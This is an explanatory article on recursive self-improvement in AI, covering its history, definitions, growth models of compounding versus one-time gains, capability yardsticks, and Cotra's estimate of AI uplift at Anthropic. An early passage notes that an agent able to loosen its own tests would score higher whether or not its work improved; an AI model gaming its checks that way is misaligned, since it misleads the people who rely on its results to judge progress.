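# Recursive self-improvement through AI-built tools: what compounding acceleration would look like and how to detect it

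## What it means for AI tools to build better AI tools

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which in turn help develop the next ones. For decades the phrase referred to a hypothetical future machine that rewrites itself. By 2026 it also referred to ordinary work at AI companies, where engineers hand programming, debugging and experiments to AI agents (models that carry out many steps on a computer by themselves), and where some of that work goes into improving the agents. The *Technical primer* that the British government's AI Security Institute published in November 2026 describes a potential feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, which produces more capable AI. Few people dispute that AI tools now help build AI tools, but there is disagreement about whether the result is a large one-time speed-up or a series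 of gains that feed further gains, so that progress keeps getting faster.

### The loop in a working team

A hypothetical team of ten engineers builds a coding agent, which consists of a language model and an agent harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. One engineer notices that the agent loses track of its earlier work on long tasks, so she asks it to write a better summariser for that work. She reviews the change, and by the next morning all ten engineers are using an agent that handles long tasks better. They then ask that agent to write a test suite, a set of automatic checks that run whenever the code changes. With these tests, the agent can try twenty versions of the next harness change overnight and discard the ones that fail, whereas an engineer previously had to check each version by hand. The better summariser helped the agent write the tests,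 which now help it find a still better summariser.

Most uses of the agent don't improve the agent itself. If the engineers have it build a billing page, they save time, but the agent is no better afterward. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post on Phil Schmid's blog, distinguishes improving an output from making a lasting improvement to the system. When an agent edits code and reruns a test until it passes, it improves an output, but the next task starts with the same agent. Adding a tool or recording a skill changes the system used for every later task. The post reserves the word "recursive" for systems that also get better at judging results and face harder tests that remain independent of them. The tests must be independent because an agent that could loosen its own tests would score higher whether or not its work improved.

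The infrastructure beneath the harness includes the clusters that run training jobs, the records of past experiments, and the data pipelines that collect and clean training data. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example from its own work in *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026). A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Favaro and Clark estimate that this would normally have taken two to three days. The fix did not improve Claude's own abilities, but work of this kind can help the next model arrive sooner.

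At the deeper layer of model training, an AI tool might write a kernel, a small program that controls how a chip carries out arithmetic, so that the same hardware gets through more of it. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, an essay in the AI Prospects newsletter, also lists automated searches for better network designs, and methods for choosing a model's settings that are often ten times as efficient as trying every combination. The essay notes that the practice is older than language models. Researchers once worked out by hand the equations for adjusting each new type of neural network, until software such as Theano automated the calculus and made the field accessible to many more people.

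Chips are the bottom layer of the AI stack. AI tools can help engineers design them, but a factory then has to make them and a data centre has to install them before anyone can train a model on them.

These layers differ most in how long an improvement takes to help with further research. A harness change can help with the next task, but a training improvement has to wait for the next model, which is usually months away, and a chip takes years. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, describes a loop by its gain (how much a rise in capability raises later research productivity) and its delay (how long the improvement takes to increase research capability). A short delay can make up for a small gain. Improvements of 2% a week, if they continued for a year, would multiply productivity by 2.8, more than a single yearly doubling. It is unclear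 whether harness improvements would continue that long around an unchanged model.

Most of these loops still depend on people. According to the AI Security Institute, AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic describes the same division of labor in an April 2026 experiment. Its researchers gave a group of Claude agents an open problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and scored the answers between a known floor and a known ceiling. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale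 models.

A self-improvement loop can be strong even when many people take part in it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses "closure" to mean the extent to which AI-generated work enters successor systems. Closure can be high when the people involved evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently. A workflow with hardly any people can still have low closure if its outputs fail evaluation or never reach the next system.

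### Where the idea came from

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, described the earliest well-known version, in which people remained central. His 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect* proposed that researchers build computer tools for intellectual work and use them first to build more such tools. Each tool would then speed up work on the next. He later called this strategy bootstrapping.

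Three years later, Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, described machines designing better machines without people. Salvaggio (2026) quotes the core of his argument in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

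That "unquestionably" rests on an assumption that later writers made explicit. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a catalogue of the field's vocabulary, includes the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is false, each machine may improve on the last by less than the one before, without ever producing an intelligence explosion.

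Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces it to his work of 2001 and 2008. In essays from 2008, he argued that Engelbart's case was not recursive enough, because the tools improved but the human brains using them did not. An AI that rewrote its own code would have no fixed part like this. Yudkowsky expected such a loop either to peter out quickly or to run away, and thought steady improvement unlikely.

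### What people now mean by the term

Engineers at AI companies today improve a model, its harness and its training code together, which resembles Engelbart's scheme at least as much as Good's. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* treats it as a whole research system, made up of the AI models and the processes for generating, testing, training and deploying their successors. This is broader than a program editing itself, and people now use the term in both senses.

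A 2026 note by two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sorts out who means what:

- Any feedback at all from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. The note attributes this usage to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk. Cunningham and colleagues object that a technology contributing to its own improvement could describe almost anything since the dawn of humanity; smiths have always made hammers with hammers.
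- Feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, so that the growth rate itself rises. The note cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.
- Full automation. Favaro and Clark mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with complete autonomy, and they write that "we are not there yet".

The same person can need more than one definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI). In his newsletter in June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI autonomously builds its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies speeds up at a compounding rate. The LessWrong post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* instead divides the term into "easy" RSI, in which AIs replace human AI researchers and build other, better AIs, and "hard" RSI, in which an AI makes a more efficient version of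 itself with its memories and goals intact.

Full automation also has degrees, and Cunningham's catalogue includes three milestones for it from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can barely keep it operating without people, "parity" when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would make the sector more productive.

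The choice of meaning matters because automation and acceleration don't always occur together. Progress at a fully automated laboratory might still slow down if each new idea were harder to find than the last, while progress at a laboratory full of people might accelerate for years. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the term aside and ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power.

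### A one-time gain and a compounding one

Uplift is how many times as much work a person or team gets done with AI tools as without them. Suppose two teams start out equal. Team A adopts a coding agent, and its uplift jumps to 5 and stays there. Team B's uplift grows by 20% every quarter because it puts some of the time it saves into building better tools.

Team A looks far more impressive in the first year. It does as much work as it would have done in 20 quarters without AI, while Team B does only 6.4 quarters' worth and ends the year with an uplift of 1.2^4, or about 2.1. Team B's uplift passes Team A's in the ninth quarter, when it reaches 1.2^9, or about 5.2, but its total work doesn't overtake Team A's until the fourteenth. After five years, Team B's uplift is 38 and Team A's is still 5.

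Team A has had a one-time gain, meaning a rise in productivity, however large, that does not itself cause further rises. Team B's gains are compounding because they raise its capacity to make further gains. A single measurement of uplift cannot distinguish the two. For example, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and a figure like that would fit either team. The company thinks the figure overstates the real gain in productivity.

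A rising series of readings is better evidence of compounding, but it is not proof. Team B would show the same 20% growth a quarter if its tools did nothing to improve one another and it bought a better model from a supplier every three months. To tell the difference, one would have to hold outside inputs constant, or at least subtract their effect, and measure the remaining growth. Compounding can also fade. If each quarter's gain were three-quarters the size of the one before (20%, then 15%, then about 11%), Team B's uplift would level off a little above 2.1, far below Team A's.

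### The yardsticks

Uplift describes people at work, and three other quantities describe the models they produce. Each of these three covers a different part of the self-improvement loop.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for a model's general ability, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many standard tests, or benchmarks. Any one benchmark stops being informative once models score near 100% on it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes a way to place models and benchmarks on one scale, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. In Epoch AI's methodology, a model with capability C has an expected score of 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))) on a benchmark of difficulty D, where α measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score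 50%. On the reasoning test ARC-AGI, which has a difficulty of about 145, the expected score rises from 25% at an ECI of 140 to 72% at 150. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so only differences and changes of slope are meaningful.

The index shares the flaws of the benchmarks it combines, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that when Epoch tried six models on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. *Epoch AI*, a third-party summary of the company's documentation, says the AECI draws on hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with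 the public ones.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. METR times human experts and runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve for the chance of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a 12-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that takes an expert 12 hours, though the model may need far less time or more. Favaro and Clark put Claude Opus 3 at about four minutes in March 2024 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours two years later. METR (2026) warned that the true value could be half or double the estimate, with wider margins for the newest models, and that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter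 than for software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the relevant abilities as getting harder to measure. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. As long as that relation holds, a straight line on an ECI chart means exponential growth in task length, and an acceleration would appear as a steeper line.

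Effective compute, a measure of what goes into a model, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a developer needs less computing power to reach a given level of ability. A company that doubles its training compute and also finds methods that need half as much has quadrupled its effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the efficiency term with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The training compute needed to match its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about two and a half times a year. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. The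 factor of 700 therefore misses any gains made there.

Compute alone can be a very misleading measure of a model's capability. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took this as bad news for proposed treaties that would police AI by monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

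## The mathematics of a one-time gain and a compounding one

Whether a gain compounds depends on what happens when one improvement goes around the loop. Suppose a team makes its coding agent 10% more productive, and the better agent helps the team find a further 5%. That 5% leads to another 2.5%, and so on. Each follow-on gain is half the size of the one before, so the loop gain is 0.5, and the total approaches 20% without passing it. In general, an improvement of size x ends up as x/(1 − g), where g is the loop gain. (Adding percentages like this is a good approximation for small gains and exact on a logarithmic scale.)

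At a loop gain of 0.9, the same 10% grows toward a total of 100%. At exactly 1, each lap adds another 10%, and the total has no limit. At 1.1, the laps add 10%, 11%, 12.1% and so on, so the total rises faster with every lap. The difference takes time to show. After five laps, the total is 41% at a loop gain of 0.9 and 61% at 1.1, and errors in measuring productivity could easily hide that gap.

A loop gain below 1 still multiplies improvements that come from elsewhere. If a supplier gives the team a 10% better model every quarter, a loop gain of 0.5 turns each 10% improvement into about 20%. But if the new models stop coming, the team's productivity levels off within a few laps.

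### The Jones growth model

The series counts laps and ignores how long they take. To describe growth over time, economists often use a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research produces new ideas. In its simplest form it is

dA/dt = m·A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is its rate of increase. For AI, A can stand for algorithmic efficiency. The factor m covers outside inputs, such as the number of researchers. The exponent φ is the elasticity of the speed of progress with respect to past progress. It combines two opposing effects. Earlier discoveries give researchers better tools, but they also use up the easiest ideas.

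Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, m·A^(φ−1), and three regimes follow:

- If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. A keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year.
- If φ equals 1, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially.
- If φ is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

Human population once behaved like the third case. According to Forethought, a research organisation that studies AI, the population took 660 years to double from 400 million to 800 million. The next three doublings, which brought it to 6.4 billion, took 140, 60 and 40 years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. This corresponds to a φ of about 2 in the Jones equation.

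Two hypothetical technologies, both starting at A = 1, show how misleading early results can be. The first has a large constant factor and a low exponent (m = 10, φ = 0.5), so A = (1 + 5t)². The second has m = 1 and φ = 1.2, so A = (1 − 0.2t)^−5.

| Time t | First technology (φ = 0.5) | Its growth rate | Second technology (φ = 1.2) | Its growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 36 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 1.25 |
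| 2 | 121 | 0.9 | 12.9 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.6 | 98 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 441 | 0.5 | 3,125 | 5 |
| 5 | 676 | 0.4 | infinite | infinite |

The first technology stays ahead until about t = 3.4, but neither its early lead nor the upward bend of its curve shows which technology will end up higher. It gains 35 in the first period, 85 in the second and 135 in the third, which looks like acceleration on an ordinary graph even though its growth rate is falling throughout. Comparing growth rates gives an earlier warning, because the second technology grows faster in percentage terms from about t = 1.3 and its growth rate rises from the start.

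When an equation predicts that a quantity will become infinite at a finite time, such as t = 5, Ord takes this as a sign that something missing from the equation must take over before then. The equation can still be useful if it fits a long stretch of the rise.

In this model, a one-time gain is a jump in m. Suppose new tools double the first technology's m from 10 to 20. Progress immediately doubles in speed, but ideas become harder to find as A rises. In the long run, A is four times as high as it would have been without the tools, but its growth rate is back to what it would have been. For a loop like this, φ is the loop gain, and the loop series gives the same answer. If m rises by 10% and φ is 0.5, the series gives a 20% increase in A, which becomes 21% with compounding included.

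A one-time gain can still be enormous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the progress curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. That pace would bring many of the dangers people associate with an intelligence explosion.

Progress can also be exponential, or faster, with φ below 1, as long as outside inputs keep growing. If φ is 0.5 and m doubles every year, A settles into quadrupling every year. A straight line on a logarithmic chart is therefore no evidence that φ is 1. Sunehag (2026) points out in *From Grind to Grasp* that having more people and machines at work, and sharing their results better, can speed up progress on the calendar even while each comparable advance takes more work than the last. By his criterion, self-improvement is recursive only if each system can make a comparable further improvement with less work than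 its predecessor needed, regardless of how fast new systems are released.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

The Jones model has a single feedback, from past progress to new progress. Cunningham and colleagues add a second one, which runs through the AI itself. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. With researchers and computing power held fixed, progress accelerates if

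d + c·r > 1

Here d is the direct effect of past progress, as in the Jones model, c is the elasticity of model capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency, and r is the elasticity of the speed of progress with respect to capability. Suppose d is 0.4, c is 2 and r is 0.2. A 1% rise in efficiency then makes models 2% more capable, which makes progress 0.4% faster. Adding the direct 0.4% gives 0.8%, which is less than the 1% rise in efficiency, so the growth rate falls. If better agents doubled r to 0.4, the total would be 1.2% and growth would accelerate.

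The elasticities multiply because each step feeds the next, so a single elasticity near zero can bring the product close to zero. If a company's models become far more capable but its researchers get no more done with them, there is no feedback loop through the AI. Capability has no natural unit, but this doesn't affect the product, because a scale that makes c ten times as large also makes r ten times as small.

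In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found direct effects well below 1, and Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software and AI algorithms suggest the same. The case for acceleration therefore depends on the loop through the AI. The direct effect can even be negative, if discoveries use up good ideas faster than they provide better tools. If d were −0.5, the loop would have to contribute more than 1.5. Two of the Cunningham group, in a note for METR, call r the most uncertain of these relationships. The paper's rough calibration puts the loop below the threshold for now, but growing stronger.

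### Why full automation is neither sufficient nor necessary

The equations show where Good's argument for an intelligence explosion can fail. Ord writes the Jones model with two more parameters. One, λ, describes duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. The other, β, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and φ equals 1 − β.

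Now suppose AI takes over all the research and the amount of computing power stays fixed. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. The research workforce now grows in proportion to A, which raises the exponent from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. The growth rate rises only if λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.75, full automation lifts the exponent from 0.25 to 0.75. The company would probably see much faster progress at first, but the growth rate would still decline. With β at 0.4, the exponent would rise from 0.6 to 1.1, and the growth rate would climb.

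This calculation assumes that more copies of an AI can make up for a lack of ability. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that in such a model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model divides research into many necessary tasks and separates progress in "capability", the share of tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in "efficiency", how much research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks.

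Efficiency gains, which make AI cheaper to run, and capability gains, which let it do more tasks, cannot replace each other. In the strictest case, research needs every task in fixed proportions. If AI can do half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and at most double total output, however efficient the AI becomes. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is ten times the original output. Efficiency gains alone are therefore limited by the tasks that only people can do. Capability gains alone also fall short, because a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks, which leaves less automated work for each.

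Tadepalli's two conditions are

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

where a 1% advance in technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of human-only tasks by μ%. The parameter σ measures how easily output on one task can make up for a shortage on another. In the long run the smaller of the two numbers decides the outcome. If λ and β are both 1 and σ is 0.5, an η of 1.2 satisfies the first condition. But a μ of 0.4 gives only 0.8 on the second, and growth eventually slows.

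In this model, the share of tasks that only humans can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Growth can still accelerate without full automation if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. This result assumes that the share keeps shrinking at a steady rate. If there were a small set of tasks that AI never learned, they would put a fixed limit on research output.

### The reproduction number

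*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* approaches the same threshold through a number that resembles the reproduction number of a disease. An epidemic grows when each case causes more than one new case. The paper's version is

R_AI = χ·a/σ

Here a is the gain, χ is the closure (the fraction of the gain that gets into successor systems), and σ (unrelated to Tadepalli's σ) is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. A small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if R_AI is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Suppose a is 3, σ is 2, and half of the potential gain gets through review, testing and training, so χ is 0.5. R_AI is then 0.75. If the company streamlines its reviews and χ rises to 0.75, R_AI becomes 1.125, and the loop becomes self-amplifying even though the model is no more intelligent than before. For this reason the paper does not tie the transition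 to any particular level of ability.

The two conditions agree if one measures capability as the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. The rate of hardening is then 1 − d and the realised gain is c·r, so R_AI is c·r/(1 − d), which exceeds 1 exactly when d + c·r does. But the loop with d = 0.4 and c·r = 0.4 has a total elasticity of 0.8 and an R_AI of 0.67, so an estimate of how close a company is to 1 means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

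Crossing the threshold may not noticeably change growth. If the total elasticity is 1.05, just above the threshold, the growth rate is proportional to A^0.05, so efficiency has to rise tenfold to make growth 12% faster. If efficiency triples every year, that takes about two years, and by then a 12% change could just as well come from a new data centre or one good idea. Conversely, more staff, money or chips speed up progress without changing R_AI in the paper's basic model, just as a larger m did not change φ in the Jones model. Fast progress is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. A better test is whether each increment of research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next.

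A loop can also run through several organisations. In a simple example with two laboratories, every improvement at one leads to a further improvement 80% as large at the same laboratory and another 30% as large at the other, through published papers, shared software and departing staff. A 10% gain at the first laboratory then leads to gains of 8% there and 3% at the second, or 11% in total, and the next round brings a total of 12.1%. Each laboratory alone has a loop gain of 0.8, so its gains would shrink with each round, but together they have a loop gain of 1.1. Someone measuring only inside one company could therefore miss the compounding.

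The same arithmetic applies to sectors. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which research in one sector raises productivity in others, and higher economic output helps fund more research. In its simple simulation, full automation of software research combined with just 5% automation elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. This model has more feedback loops than the one with fixed computing power, so it crosses the threshold more easily. When revenue from AI pays for more chips, the chips become part of the loop instead of an outside input.

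### The time each lap takes

In the Jones model, each tiny advance immediately speeds up the next one, whereas real improvements involve a delay. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the "generation time" and argues that models of intelligence explosions have neglected it.

Suppose improvements to the second technology in the table take effect only at the end of each lap, and each lap lasts half a unit of time. At t = 5, where the original equation gives infinity, A reaches only about 370. A keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite in finite time, because any finite period contains finitely many laps and each adds a finite amount.

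Growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if the laps shrink towards zero quickly enough. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on the computers they were improving. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. If the laps shrank more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter of the first and so on, their total time would be unlimited and the speed would never become infinite.

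Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero, since each kind of improvement probably needs some minimum time. He sketches a plausible alternative in which growth starts at the exponential rate that human researchers achieve, then speeds up as AI shortens each generation. Once generations can get no shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and it finally levels off as the technology nears its limits. Acceleration can therefore sustain itself for a time without anything becoming infinite.

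Extra resources cannot fully compensate for slow laps. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a loop with an R_AI of 1.5 enlarges the effect of an improvement by at most half per lap, however many people and chips work on it. To go faster, the company has to shorten the lap or raise R_AI.

### Growth spurts and ceilings

So far the elasticities have been constants, but in practice they change as a technology improves, so a loop above the threshold this year can be below it the next. Tadepalli distinguishes acceleration at one moment from acceleration that continues however far the technology advances.

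AI is likely to help with some parts of model development more than others. Cunningham and colleagues analyse an algorithm made of two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose each uses half the computing power at first. If AI makes its process twice as efficient, the algorithm needs 75% of the original computing power. If AI makes it ten times as efficient, the algorithm still needs 55%, and no further improvement to that process can bring the total below 50%. At the start, a 1% improvement in the process saves about 0.5% of the total. After the tenfold improvement, it saves only 0.09% of the new total, so the feedback through this process is less than a fifth as strong. Progress stalls until AI starts to help with the other process.

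Some processes also have limited room to improve. A kernel that already runs at 50% of a chip's possible speed can become at most twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest boosts where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a trained model run faster, and smaller ones where it takes many, as in designing new architectures. Rapid progress in the first kind of work is therefore weak evidence about progress in the second.

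AI feedback can matter a great deal even if R_AI rises above 1 only briefly or never does. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* simulates a technology that becomes harder to improve as it approaches a limit. In one run, R_AI starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 and drops below 1 again when the technology is 30% of the way to the limit. The technology gets 50% of the way in 12.9 years, compared with 24 years without feedback, and 80% of the way in about 25 years instead of 96. Even feedback that never brings R_AI close to 1 cuts the 96 years to 74. These figures are not forecasts, because no data yet constrain most of the assumed values.

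The limit can move, because a new architecture or training method may open up further improvements, raise R_AI and start another spurt. Sunehag describes a similar pattern of S-shaped curves, in which a method develops slowly, spreads quickly and then yields less and less until a new way of working starts the next curve. Over a long period, a run of such spurts might look like continuous acceleration, although each would depend on a breakthrough that the loop may or may not supply.

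Ord regards a measured elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, because the outcome depends on the whole future course of the curve and measurements cover only a short stretch of it. He also suggests watching how the elasticity changes and how far generation times can fall. The METR note lists several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power, but finds none of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

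### Narrow and broad abilities

The loop depends only on abilities that help with AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which an AI uses to find better algorithms, from broad capability, which makes it useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability appears in their condition for accelerating algorithmic efficiency.

Broad capability will also accelerate only if better algorithms keep improving it. Suppose the total elasticity of the research loop is 1.2, but each 1% rise in efficiency also weakens the link from efficiency to broad capability by 0.3%. Cunningham and colleagues call this change in an elasticity a "superelasticity", here −0.3. After efficiency has risen tenfold, it is growing 58% faster than at the start. But the link to broad capability has lost half its strength, so broad capability is growing about 21% more slowly. Customers would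 see progress slow down even though the company's engineers saw their own work accelerate.

Acceleration could be narrow if AI learned mainly from tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as writing code that passes tests or proving theorems. Judging a business strategy or a lesson plan takes much longer and requires data that may not exist. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term, though even narrow acceleration would cover much of mathematics and programming.

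The choice of measure can create a similar illusion. Ord gives the example of a system's average time between mistakes, which rises towards infinity as the system approaches perfect accuracy on some set of tasks, while the percentage of correct answers rises only slowly towards 100. METR's time horizon behaves somewhat similarly. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the model might still be poor at learning on the job or coming up with original ideas.

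Even when a measure has no ceiling, the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a program that gains the same number of points each year also multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor each year. A claim that AI progress is accelerating therefore has to specify the scale as well as the ability.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to improve benchmark scores might also discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning after release. Such algorithms could help with work for which training data are scarce, which would strengthen the link between narrow progress and broad capability.

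## The case that compounding has begun

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with most of the speed-up. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) makes the fullest argument that this marks the start of compounding. Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and did not see the evidence that Anthropic redacted. She considers the finding the most important news for judging the risks of AI in about two years. From the doubling, she works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be doing their own work, and then asks where that leads if it continues.

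### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra measures progress in effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic improvement. If effective compute grows twice as fast while training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must supply all the extra growth. How much faster they must improve depends on their share of the earlier growth. If algorithms and training compute each contributed one unit, doubling the total to four leaves three for algorithms, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms contributed two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra suggests a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

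The doubling is uncertain, and every later step magnifies any error in it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models.

The second step goes from algorithms to people. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so faster researchers do not speed up research in proportion. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, makes the point with the Manhattan Project: if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, the bomb would not have taken half the time. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists often use to combine inputs, and gives labour and experiments equal weight:

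speed of algorithmic progress = (labour)^0.5 × (experiment compute)^0.5

Each quantity is relative to its old trend. If experiment compute stays on trend, researchers must work four times as fast to double the speed of algorithmic progress and nine times as fast to triple it, which gives her range of 4 to 9.

The equal weights are a simplification. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute in a similar model, which would lower the range to between 3.5 and 7.4. If labour's weight were only a third, the range would be 8 to 27. A higher range wouldn't strengthen Cotra's case, because the more uplift the formula requires, the harder it is to believe that AI provided it, and the more likely it is that something else sped up Anthropic's progress.

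Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the other cause was computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not in experiment compute. A company whose researchers had just become far more productive would want to give them more chips for experiments. If Anthropic had twice the experiment compute that the old trend implied, Greenblatt's model gives 1.24 times the overall progress with no change in AI uplift. In Cotra's formula, the same doubling halves the uplift she needs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculates that if experiment compute grew in proportion to AI uplift, AI would account for less than 50% of the acceleration, compared with METR's guess of about 80%.

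Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, which is reasonable but indirect. AI may also have caused the extra spending by making it worthwhile to give researchers more compute. Even so, a loop that speeds up only when someone buys more chips is not self-sustaining in the sense used in the previous section.

Cotra's third step accounts for faster progress using up easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power offset this and kept progress at its old rate. Sustaining a faster rate requires labour to grow faster, but Anthropic cannot hire much faster than before, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to maintain that pace. Cotra reckons that after several months of this, the uplift must be above her earlier estimate of 4 to 9. She settles on about 10 but says that substantially more or less is plausible.

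Suppose the extra progress has already made algorithms twice as efficient as they would have been at the old pace, and that this makes the next advance 20% slower for the same effort. Labour must then rise by a further factor of 1.56 (the square of 1/0.8), which raises the uplift from 6.3 to 9.8. With a 30% slowdown, the uplift would be almost 13. This adjustment raises Cotra's estimate of today's uplift, but it also counts against her forecast, because the same effect will make ideas even harder to find next year.

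The table starts from a case within Cotra's range and changes one assumption at a time. In the starting case, progress doubles, algorithms accounted for two-thirds of the earlier growth, labour and experiments matter equally, and experiment compute stays on trend.

| Change to the starting case | How much faster algorithms must improve | How much faster researchers must work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
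| Algorithms supplied half of earlier growth | 3 times | 9 times |
| Overall progress is 1.1 times as fast | 1.15 times | 1.3 times |
| Overall progress is 1.4 times as fast | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| Overall progress is 2.9 times as fast | 3.9 times | 15 times |
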